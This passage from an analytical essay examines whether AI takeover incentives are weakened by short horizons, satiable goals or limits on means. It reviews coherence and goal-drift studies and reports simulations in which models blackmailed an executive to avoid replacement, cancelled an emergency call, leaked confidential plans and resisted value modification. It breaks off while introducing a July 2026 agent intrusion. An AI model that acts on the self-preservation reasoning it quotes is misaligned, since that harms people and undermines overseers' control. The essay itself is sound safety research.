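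The same trade-off could lead a bounded-optimal AI to destroy its own power supply. Suppose the disruptive plan's true chance of success is 2%, which makes it worth only 20. An AI that believes the chance is 10% loses 60 by choosing it over the routine plan. A slow check would reveal the mistake, but it uses time worth 0.01 on every decision. If the AI faces such a choice once in 10,000 decisions, the check prevents an average loss of only 0.006 per decision, so the best program leaves it out. A program could run the check only on decisions that seem important, but recognising those decisions also takes computing power.

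Bounded optimality can weaken the motive for seizing power. On most days, a program that routes parcels gains nothing from being able to plan a takeover, so the best program for that job may lack that ability.

Limited memory can help cooperation. If two players with unlimited reasoning know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, they betray each other from the start. Betrayal is the best move in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that players with limited enough memory can sustain mostly cooperative play. An AI that can't work out when it will stop needing people might likewise cooperate for longer than one that can.

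### Short horizons

Carlsmith, in an essay on whether AI systems with alien motives could be safe, points out that the benefits of seizing power take time to arrive. An AI that cares only about the near future has less reason to attempt it, as Saklakov's model also implies. If the routine plan yields 80 now and the disruptive plan yields 100 one step later, a discount factor of 0.5 reduces the disruptive plan's value to 50, so the AI chooses the routine one.

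Now suppose the routine plan yields 80 at every step, and the AI finds a way to get 200 at once by burning out its power supply, after which it gets nothing. With the same discount factor, its future routine work is worth 160, so it burns out the supply. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9, would reverse both choices. It would attempt the takeover, which is worth 90 to it, but spare the power supply, because its routine work is worth 800.

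Shortening an AI's time horizon can make a planned takeover less likely and careless damage more likely. That damage would probably be smaller than a takeover's, since an AI that ignores long-term outcomes won't spend months preparing for them. Carlsmith thinks short-sighted AI systems could still do useful work, such as monitoring other systems for suspicious behaviour.

### Satiable goals

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI with a closed-ended goal may have little use for most of the payoff of 1,000 from a successful disruption. Forethought discusses a related proposal for risk-averse AI systems, which would value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such systems can still maximise expected utility, but this diminishing value makes large gambles less attractive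 to them.

| How the AI values what it gets | Chance of success above which it disrupts |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 8% |
| By the square root of the amount | 28% |
| In proportion up to 100, with no value beyond that | 80% |
| In proportion up to 80, with no value beyond that | Never |

Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, doubt that an AI would be so easily satisfied. If it has a large mixture of preferences, at least one is probably open-ended, and the AI will always want a little more matter and energy to satisfy it. Carlsmith replies that this assumes seizing power has almost no downside. Suppose the AI in the last row also has a minor open-ended wish that makes a successful disruption worth 85 to it instead of 80. It would then disrupt only if its chance of success were above 94%. A superintelligence might have such a chance, but a less capable system would be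 risking nearly everything it wanted for a small gain.

A satiable goal can still lead to conflict if people might prevent the AI from achieving it. Suppose the AI's goal is fully satisfied at a value of 80, which its routine plan would deliver, but there is a 10% chance that people will shut it down before it finishes. The plan's expected value is then 72, and the AI would choose disruption if that gave it more than a 90% chance of reaching 80.

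Satiable goals, which an AI can fully achieve, also affect restraint. An AI close to achieving such a goal has a lot to lose and will protect its power supply, but only until it succeeds.

### Limits on means

Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, which is a limit on the means he will use. Carlsmith hopes to give AI systems similar limits, which would filter out some actions. An AI that refuses to lie would reject any action that involves lying, even if telling the truth now will lead it to tell five lies later.

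An AI that refuses to break into other people's systems will reject a plan that involves a break-in, whether the chance of success is 2%, 10% or 90%. Its refusal therefore protects people even if its estimates are badly wrong. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose choice would stay the same whatever goal it had.

A limit on an AI's methods can fail if the AI finds a similar method that the limit permits. An AI that won't break into a power company's network might persuade an employee to hand over a password. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. The problem is worse when an AI has many routes to power, so he also wants developers to restrict what the AI is able to do.

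A limit may also carry too little weight. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea, because an AI with an overly strong aversion to breaking a rule would be less useful. Suppose instead that the AI counts breaking in as a loss of 50. The disruptive plan is then worth 50 at a 10% chance of success, and the AI refrains. At a 20% chance, the plan is worth 150, and the AI goes ahead. A limit that holds while an AI is weak could fail as the AI becomes more capable, even if its values never change.

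Limiting the means an AI may use does not ensure that it looks after its supplies. It could exhaust a region's fuel by buying it legally, and it might let people switch it off if it could prevent this only by lying. The argument from dependence assumes that an AI does what its survival requires, but an AI with strict limits will sometimes not do so.

### Disruption that defeats itself

An AI that mistakes a 2% chance of success for 10% will fail 98 times in 100, but the power company's customers may lose their electricity even when it fails. If other AI systems underestimate their chances and hold back, that does not undo the harm.

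The risk grows with the number of systems that face the choice. If only one AI system in 20 overestimates its chances badly enough to disrupt, and 50 systems decide independently, the chance that at least one disrupts is 92%. Copies of the same model might all make the same mistake, apart from random variation between runs. The chance of any disruption would then be closer to 5%, but all 50 could act at once.

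People have often destroyed things they relied on. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl destroyed their reactor during a test meant to improve its safety. In 1992 Canada closed the cod fishery off Newfoundland because the stock had collapsed from overfishing, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. Government scientists had overestimated the stock during the 1980s, much as the AI in the example overestimates its chances.

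The cod fishery also had a problem that better estimates alone wouldn't have solved. Each boat kept its whole catch but shared the loss of fish with every other boat. AI systems that share a power grid could be in the same position. Suppose each of ten systems can gain 30 units by overloading the grid, which does 100 units of damage, split equally among the ten. Each system is 20 units better off if it overloads the grid, whatever the others do. But if all ten do so, each gains 30 and loses 100, leaving it 70 units worse off. The systems could therefore ruin the grid even if each one correctly estimated how much it needed it.

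One reader of Forethought's newsletter worries that making AI systems risk-averse would remove the warning that a failed rebellion could give people, because a cautious AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply is that people could pay AI systems to reveal evidence that they or others are misaligned, which would provide a similar warning without the damage. This is a good alternative if the payment is attractive and the AI trusts people to pay it. A risk-averse AI would also make fewer attempts to rebel. In the table above, an AI that values resources by their square root holds back when its chance of success is between 8% and 28%, a range in which most attempts would fail.

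### Whether better planning removes the mistakes

The main reply is that developers and competition will push AI systems to plan better. An AI that kept giving up 80 for gambles worth 20 would lose customers to one that didn't. Like the pressure towards coherence, this pressure should work well for choices that an AI makes often.

Better training can also turn an apparently restrained agent into an ambitious one. Turner and Tadepalli describe Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about searching a temple for treasure. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could make it seek treasure elsewhere. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, probably could. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will likewise produce agents able to pursue goals that require power. If so, some of the apparent restraint in weaker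 agents is only a lack of ability.

Training improves an AI's judgement mainly where the AI can try something and see the result. No company will let its AI repeatedly damage a real power grid to learn the odds, and a simulation is only as accurate as its builders' knowledge. An AI could therefore be excellent at its daily work and still mistake a 2% chance for a 10% chance when judging actions it couldn't practise.

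Competition might not favour maximisers in unfamiliar situations such as a takeover, where the odds are unknown. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, review more than 60 years of research and find that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the odds are known but can be highly effective when they aren't.

The pressure for longer horizons seems stronger. Carlsmith takes it more seriously than any other reason to expect AI systems with long-term aims, because companies will want systems that can work towards results over several years. But he sees no strong commercial reason to make an AI care about the indefinite future. Companies also want AI systems that follow instructions, including instructions to obey the law. Competition could weaken this limit, because an AI that obeys the law will sometimes earn less than one that breaks it unnoticed. But a company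 that might be liable for the crime has reason to keep the limit.

An AI's planning may improve unevenly, even if it improves in every respect. An AI quickly finds out whether it has broken into a computer, but, as Heninger argued, it can't easily test whether it could run its own supply chain. It might therefore learn to carry out a disruptive plan long before it could judge whether it would survive the result.

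## How consistently current AI systems pursue goals

An AI that spared its suppliers until it could replace them would have to keep the same aim for years, as would one that spent those years preparing an attack. Researchers have used three kinds of test to measure how consistent current AI systems are. All three have been said to measure "coherence", so people often cite the result of one as if it came from another.

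| What researchers ask | How they test it | What a perfect score would not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Do the system's choices fit one ranking of outcomes? | They make it choose between many pairs of outcomes | Actions that ignore the ranking |
| Do repeated runs give the same result? | They set it the same task many times | The same mistake in every run |
| Does it keep its goal through a long task? | They assign a goal, then tempt it towards another | Having no goal once the task ends |

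A system can do well on one test of consistency and badly on another. An AI that lost track of its assignment after exactly fifty steps in every run would behave repeatably but be useless for long projects. An AI that ranked hundreds of outcomes without contradicting itself might still solve the same maths problem only half the time.

### Whether choices fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program picked the pairs likely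 to be most informative.

They then looked for a set of values that would explain all of a model's choices. They assumed that the value a model places on an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If a model values the parrot at 1 on average and a goldfish at 0, each with a variance of 0.5, it should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of averages and variances correctly predicts choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences roughly fit a single ranking.

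Larger models fitted better and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes were circular. This is far below the 25% expected from random choices, since three pairwise choices can turn out in eight ways and two of these are circular. Some of the remaining circles may come from random choices between outcomes that the model values almost equally.

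Larger models also came closer to valuing each gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves, such as the chance that a particular candidate wins an election. They also seemed to value some situations as means to an end. In 20 small scenarios, each of two starting points could lead to a good or a bad ending, with, for example, a 70% chance of the good ending from one and 20% from the other. Larger models valued the starting points more in line with the endings they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds.

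These results are some of the best evidence that language models have preferences resembling those in the coherence axioms, but they concern only what models say they would choose. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models failed to name the option they valued most in nearly 40% of cases, even though nothing was at stake.

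### What forced choices can hide

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot say that it is unable to compare two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. A better test, based on Thornley's distinction between indifference and a preferential gap, would be to improve one option slightly and see whether a model that had been evenly divided now reliably chose it. Without such a test, the results don't show whether a capable AI would lack the gaps that might leave it with no preference about being switched off.

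Combining results from the two orders is a sensible way to correct for a model's habit of favouring whichever option comes first, but it can also hide how strong that habit is. Suppose a model chooses the parrot every time it comes first but only 20% of the time when it comes second. The order changes most of its answers, yet its combined score of 60% looks like a mild preference for parrots.

The wording of a question also affects which preferences a model expresses. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. The exchange rate comes from a curve fitted for each country, in which the value of saving N lives is a × ln(N) + b, so it is sensitive to small errors. If a is 1 for both countries, an error of 0.7 in one country's b doubles or halves the rate. The model's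 choices may well reveal a bias that doesn't show in its direct answers, but the ten-to-one figure is much less certain than the direction of the bias.

The evidence that wording matters is stronger for questions with right answers. Romanou and colleagues (2026), cited in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can lower a model's accuracy by up to 12%. Wording could easily matter at least as much for questions about preferences, which have no right answer to keep the model's replies steady.

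### Patience and resistance to change

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. They left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to fit a curve. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models' answers generally fitted this pattern better than they fitted the constant discount factor in Saklakov's model.

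An agent that discounts this way may abandon its own plans. Suppose it divides each sum by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in four months, because the later payment is worth $833 to it today. If both payments are two years further away, they are worth $172 and $227 to it today, so it plans to wait for the larger one. But after two years, it takes the $1,000. An AI like this could plan to leave a power grid alone for the sake of its future, then damage it once doing so offered a quick gain. Choices about imaginary money are weak evidence that any current model would do this, but they give a reason to doubt that a consistent ranking today guarantees a consistent plan.

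Some of the stated preferences resemble instrumental goals. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, although this doesn't show that they resist retraining. Most models moderately favoured gaining power without coercion, but larger models more strongly disliked gaining it by force. If this dislike governed behaviour, it would protect against a takeover better than an AI's dependence on people, because it would apply even when the AI was likely to succeed.

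Developers can also change such preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. A stable preference ranking in one version of a model may therefore disappear in the next.

### Whether repeated runs agree

Even when a model has a clear preference on average, a single reply may not show it. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it switched between the two possible answers in almost every run. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, but it shows how little one reply can reveal about a model's attitude to shutdown.

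Their paper tests an idea that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. He expected more intelligent systems to be more of a "hot mess", pursuing inconsistent goals and undermining their own efforts, and he surveyed 14 people to test this. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each one's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Within each category, those that seemed more intelligent also seemed less consistent.

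The judges were a small group of Sohl-Dickstein's acquaintances, and they disagreed widely about consistency. They may also have had trouble recognising the goals of more intelligent beings. An organisation can pursue so many projects that it looks inconsistent, yet be much better at achieving its goals than when it was small. The survey is therefore weak evidence, though it does give a reason to investigate the question.

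### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's errors into bias, which comes from errors in its typical behaviour, and variance, which comes from differences between runs. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of runs, and each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each failure is 1 away from the target, so the average squared error is 0.40. The model's average score is 0.6, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The remaining 0.24 is variance. They call the variance share "error-incoherence", which here is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6.

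| Runs that succeed | Squared error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

On a single pass-or-fail test, the variance share always equals the success rate. A model that improves from 60% to 90% becomes much more reliable, but its variance share also rises, from 0.6 to 0.9. The share is more informative across many tests. Among models that succeed half the time overall, one with an even chance on every test has a share of 0.5, while one that always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest has a share of 0.

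The paper uses this squared-error measure for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents repair faults in real software and automated tests check the result. For multiple-choice questions, its main measure compares probabilities. Each run gives a probability for every option, and

average error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

where y is the right answer, f is the set of probabilities from one run and f̄ is a kind of average over all runs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is bias and the second is variance. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with the Brier score, which applies squared error to all the options at once.

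The variance share of a model's Brier score also depends on how scattered its mistakes are. If a model is right in 60% of runs and picks the same wrong option in the others, the share is 0.6. If it is right just as often but spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options, the share rises to about 0.73.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times. Besides SWE-bench, they used difficult science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about a model's attitude to matters such as its own survival.

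The variance share rose with the length of reasoning in all these settings. The software results are the most informative because agents generally passed fewer tests on tasks that took more actions. On a single test, a lower success rate would reduce the variance share. The share rose instead, so a larger proportion of the failures on longer tasks must have been on tests that the same agent passed in some of its other runs.

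Harder questions also tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers compared runs on the same question, splitting each model's runs at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had a much higher variance share, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Allowing models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved their results and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4.

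The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest group, its share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

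In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy the steps of an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical surface. The models then had to search on their own, starting each step from where the last one ended. Bias again fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

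Averaging E independent attempts by a model reduces the variance to 1/E of its original size and leaves the bias unchanged. In the example with 60% success, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and the variance share from 0.6 to about 0.27. An AI can do this with exam questions but not with many actions in the world, because it can't repeat an action such as shutting down a power station and average the results.

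### Disputes over the hot mess

In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. If failures were usually like this, an AI would be unlikely to prepare at length for a takeover, but it would also be unlikely to do the careful planning that is supposed to make it spare what it depends on.

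Critics objected to the word "incoherence". A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would have a variance share of 99.9%, yet it would almost never fail. A broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would have a share of zero. Members of the team agreed that the word had caused confusion and revised the summary to say that the measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes. A high variance share therefore cannot show that an AI would be bad at carrying out a plan.

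Another objection is that varied behaviour can be deliberate. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a novelist may want a different plot each time. This matters little for exam questions with one right answer, but it would matter for an AI competing with people, because unpredictability could be part of its strategy.

Critics also said the paper exaggerated the effect of model size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the variance share on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the share rose with capability in two of the three settings the paper highlights, the survey and the search experiment, and that the results for language models were mixed. The revised summary fairly describes the relationship as "inconsistent".

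The finding that models are less consistent when they reason for longer is more robust, but its cause is unclear. A critic pointed out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two answers, while a longer chain could lead to several. Longer runs would then disagree more because of the question, regardless of who was answering it. Comparing runs on the same question does not rule this out. The correlation still matters to anyone who relies on long runs, but it doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent.

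A larger gap separates these experiments from the conclusion about misaligned goals. A small model that can't follow a search algorithm has high bias because it lacks the ability, not because it is pursuing a different goal. Hägele and colleagues also say they don't think their tasks had badly specified training goals, and they worry that bias would dominate where such flaws exist. Their tests were therefore unlikely to reveal an AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal.

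Sohl-Dickstein argued that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. That is true once the AI acts on its hidden goal. Until then, an AI like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn might pass almost every test and fail only through occasional random slips, so nearly all its error would count as variance by the measure in the table above. A high variance share is reassuring only if the tests include situations in which a hidden goal would change the AI's behaviour.

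Critics added that AI companies are trying hard to build systems that stay on task through long projects. Sohl-Dickstein answered that companies try to reduce errors overall and don't specifically target the balance between bias and variance. Both points can be right, because an agent might complete much longer tasks than its predecessors and still fail erratically on the rare occasions when it fails.

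### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for it by having language models manage the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm. They prompted the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented one quarter of trading, and no stock served both goals.

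During the simulation, the agent read news of successful competitors and emails from unhappy employees and investors. These all favoured the other goal, but none directly instructed the agent to switch. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness worked better than blunt demands. For example, an email might say that higher profits would help pension funds.

The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of an agent's budget spent on the assigned goal. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each condition.

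When the prompt simply stated a profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the prompt stated an emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell greatly in every model when the prompt added that the agent had "one and only" one goal and should ignore the other. Some of the apparent drift may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human manager might also respond to investors' concerns unless told not to.

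In a harder test, agents had to make money first in order to reduce emissions later, and to recognise when they had raised enough to return to their original goal. This resembles the danger that an AI will come to treat money or power as a final goal after pursuing it as an instrumental one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. The other models also tended to drift more through inaction than through action.

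Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the money-making phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most models drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own record. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, so it is tentative.

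### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used clearer instructions and ten runs for most experiments. Their score allows an agent to recover from earlier mistakes:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

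An agent with $80 in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones scores 0.2. One that corrects its holdings returns to zero.

Over 30 steps of pressure towards the other goal, every newer model's drift score stayed at or very near zero. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. This is clear progress on the test, but Arike and colleagues had already warned that their simulation was too easy to be useful for comparing future models. A score of zero shows that a model can resist a few dozen steps of fairly crude persuasion when the two goals are easy to tell apart.

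Menon and colleagues had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With extended reasoning turned on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

Recovery was harder still when GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps pursuing a temporary goal before the newer models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero within ten steps. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept stocks they should have sold. An agent can therefore describe its goal accurately and still fail to undo work that conflicts with it. This could matter when a company starts a project with a cheap model and finishes it with a better one.

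In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the original prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. The models that kept the old goal failed, perhaps because they did not notice the change or because they gave more weight to their earlier actions. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that resists drift may also be harder to correct, so less drift is not always safer.

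Models that followed the original prompt more often were not reliably better at resisting drift. When a user's message contradicted the prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most likely to inherit drift. Some models that inherited less drift usually followed the user instead.

The researchers also built a simulated emergency room where the agent's assigned goal was to treat insured patients first. Pressure came from administrators' messages and the deaths of critically ill patients. They found that the effect of another agent's record depended heavily on the setting. Departures from the goal are also harder to interpret in this scenario, because an agent that treats a dying patient before an insured one may be acting on values from its training rather than losing track of its instructions.

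### Longer tasks

The length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues (2025), cited by Menon and colleagues, found that the length of task at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

Growth this fast would be hard to explain if agents regularly lost track of what they were doing. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of making a mistake from which it never recovers will complete a task of about 693 steps half the time. Halving that chance doubles the length to about 1,386 steps. To double the length several times, agents must make far fewer serious mistakes, such as forgetting the goal, or recover from far more of them.

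But task length doesn't show how the other half of the attempts fail. An agent might lack a skill, run out of time, or finish something other than what the user asked for. So agents can complete longer tasks while variance still accounts for a large share of their errors. If an agent's success rate on a one-hour task rises from 60% to 90%, it is more useful, even if its remaining failures are as unpredictable as before.

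The newest models in the drift study date from 2025, and its simulations lasted only a few dozen steps. Its results are therefore weak evidence about agents that work for days, write notes for themselves and pass jobs to other agents. Such agents would have more chances to check their instructions, but they would also read much more of their own and other agents' earlier work, which is where Menon and colleagues found the weakness.

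### Goals across separate deployments

None of these experiments has shown that an AI holds a lasting goal across separate deployments, meaning separate uses of the same system for different people and tasks. Mazeika and colleagues come closest, because they collected each choice independently and found that a model can express similar preferences in many conversations without remembering any of them. However, a model that says it prefers an outcome may not work towards it.

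To test whether a model has a lasting goal, researchers might have it write software for a bank, plan deliveries for a hospital and manage a warehouse. They would look for the same unassigned aim in all three jobs, and for signs that the model did its assigned work less well to advance that aim. For example, a slight preference for running on more computers would be much stronger evidence if the model arranged this for itself in every job than if it chose that option from a list.

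The trading simulations could not have revealed a lasting goal, because the prompt supplied the goal and it lasted only as long as the simulation. Arike and colleagues recommend studying goals that models acquire in training. They cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which models sometimes tried to protect their values from modification, although no prompt told them to. This is a reason not to conclude that models have no lasting goals just because evidence for them is lacking.

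The argument from dependence and the usual argument for a takeover both require the AI to have a lasting goal, but people could supply one. The better models in the trading tests kept to a clearly stated goal under pressure, so an AI with no lasting goal of its own could still pursue a user's goal for months if the user put it in the prompt of every session.

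## What AI agents do when restraint conflicts with the task

An agent with no lasting goal of its own may still do serious harm to achieve the goal in its prompt. In 2025 simulations, many language models chose blackmail when they learned that a company planned to replace them. In July 2026, agents in two separate cybersecurity evaluations acted against real people and organisations. A few agents held back, and their recorded reasoning gives some clues about why.

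### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent deliberately does harm because of a threat to itself or a conflict over its goal. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the design. Researchers told each of 16 models that a company had bought it to manage email on its own. They often gave it a harmless goal as well, such as promoting American industry. In the company's emails, the model could read that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair.

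When the replacement would have different goals, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs. Among five leading models from five companies, the lowest rate was 79%. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. The models cancelled it in about 60% of runs on average, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

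Another scenario involved no threat to the model. A competitor asked for confidential plans. Leaking them would advance the model's assigned goal, but the researchers made clear that it would not improve the model's own position. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%. These leaks are good evidence that an assigned goal can lead a model to misconduct even when its survival is not at stake.

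The blackmail is harder to interpret because models also blackmailed at high rates when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would share their goals. In one run, Opus 4 reasoned that it couldn't verify Kyle's claim about shared goals, and that after a wipe "I lose all ability to advance my mandate". This is the same argument as Russell's coffee-fetching example, in which survival is a means of doing an assigned job. GPT-4.5 weighed the risk of acting unethically against an "existential threat". Both models considered consequences for themselves, at least in their written reasoning.

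In control versions without these pressures, the only misbehavior was a single leak in 100 samples from Llama 4 Maverick. So the models were responding to the situation in the prompt. Like the trading simulations, these tests can't reveal a lasting goal.

### Objections to the scenarios

The scenarios left the models few choices. In some versions, emails showed that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib thinks many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first, so the 96% figure is not a forecast of how often an AI email manager would blackmail someone. As he notes, companies replace models all the time, but the old model rarely gets both a warning and a damaging secret.

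The models may also have suspected they were being tested. When asked to consider this possibility, they misbehaved less in the runs where they thought the scenario was fake. Salib infers that they might behave worse in real use. This is plausible, but the researchers did not choose which runs would arouse suspicion, and a model that stops to question the scenario might also be more careful in other ways.

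Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail. If this explanation is right, the model resorted to blackmail because it had adopted a role, not because it had a lasting wish to survive. But an agent playing a villain could still send real threats if it had access to real email.

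### How newer Claude models score

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of this research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in every run of the test. The company attributes the earlier failures mainly to its safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and not covered agents using tools.

The training experiments show how much the choice of examples matters. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI declined to misbehave. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised *users* on ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

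Success with the advice conversations is more encouraging because those conversations never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Training on scenarios close to the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action in some situations.

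These experiments changed the models' behavior without changing what the models stood to lose, so self-interest can't explain the improvement. Trained values are a better explanation. Newer models may also get perfect scores partly because they recognize the test, since the training data of models trained after Anthropic published the scenarios could include descriptions of them. Recognition can't explain the experimental results, because Anthropic had collected the original training data for the models in the experiments before it published the scenarios.

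### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, to investigate. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

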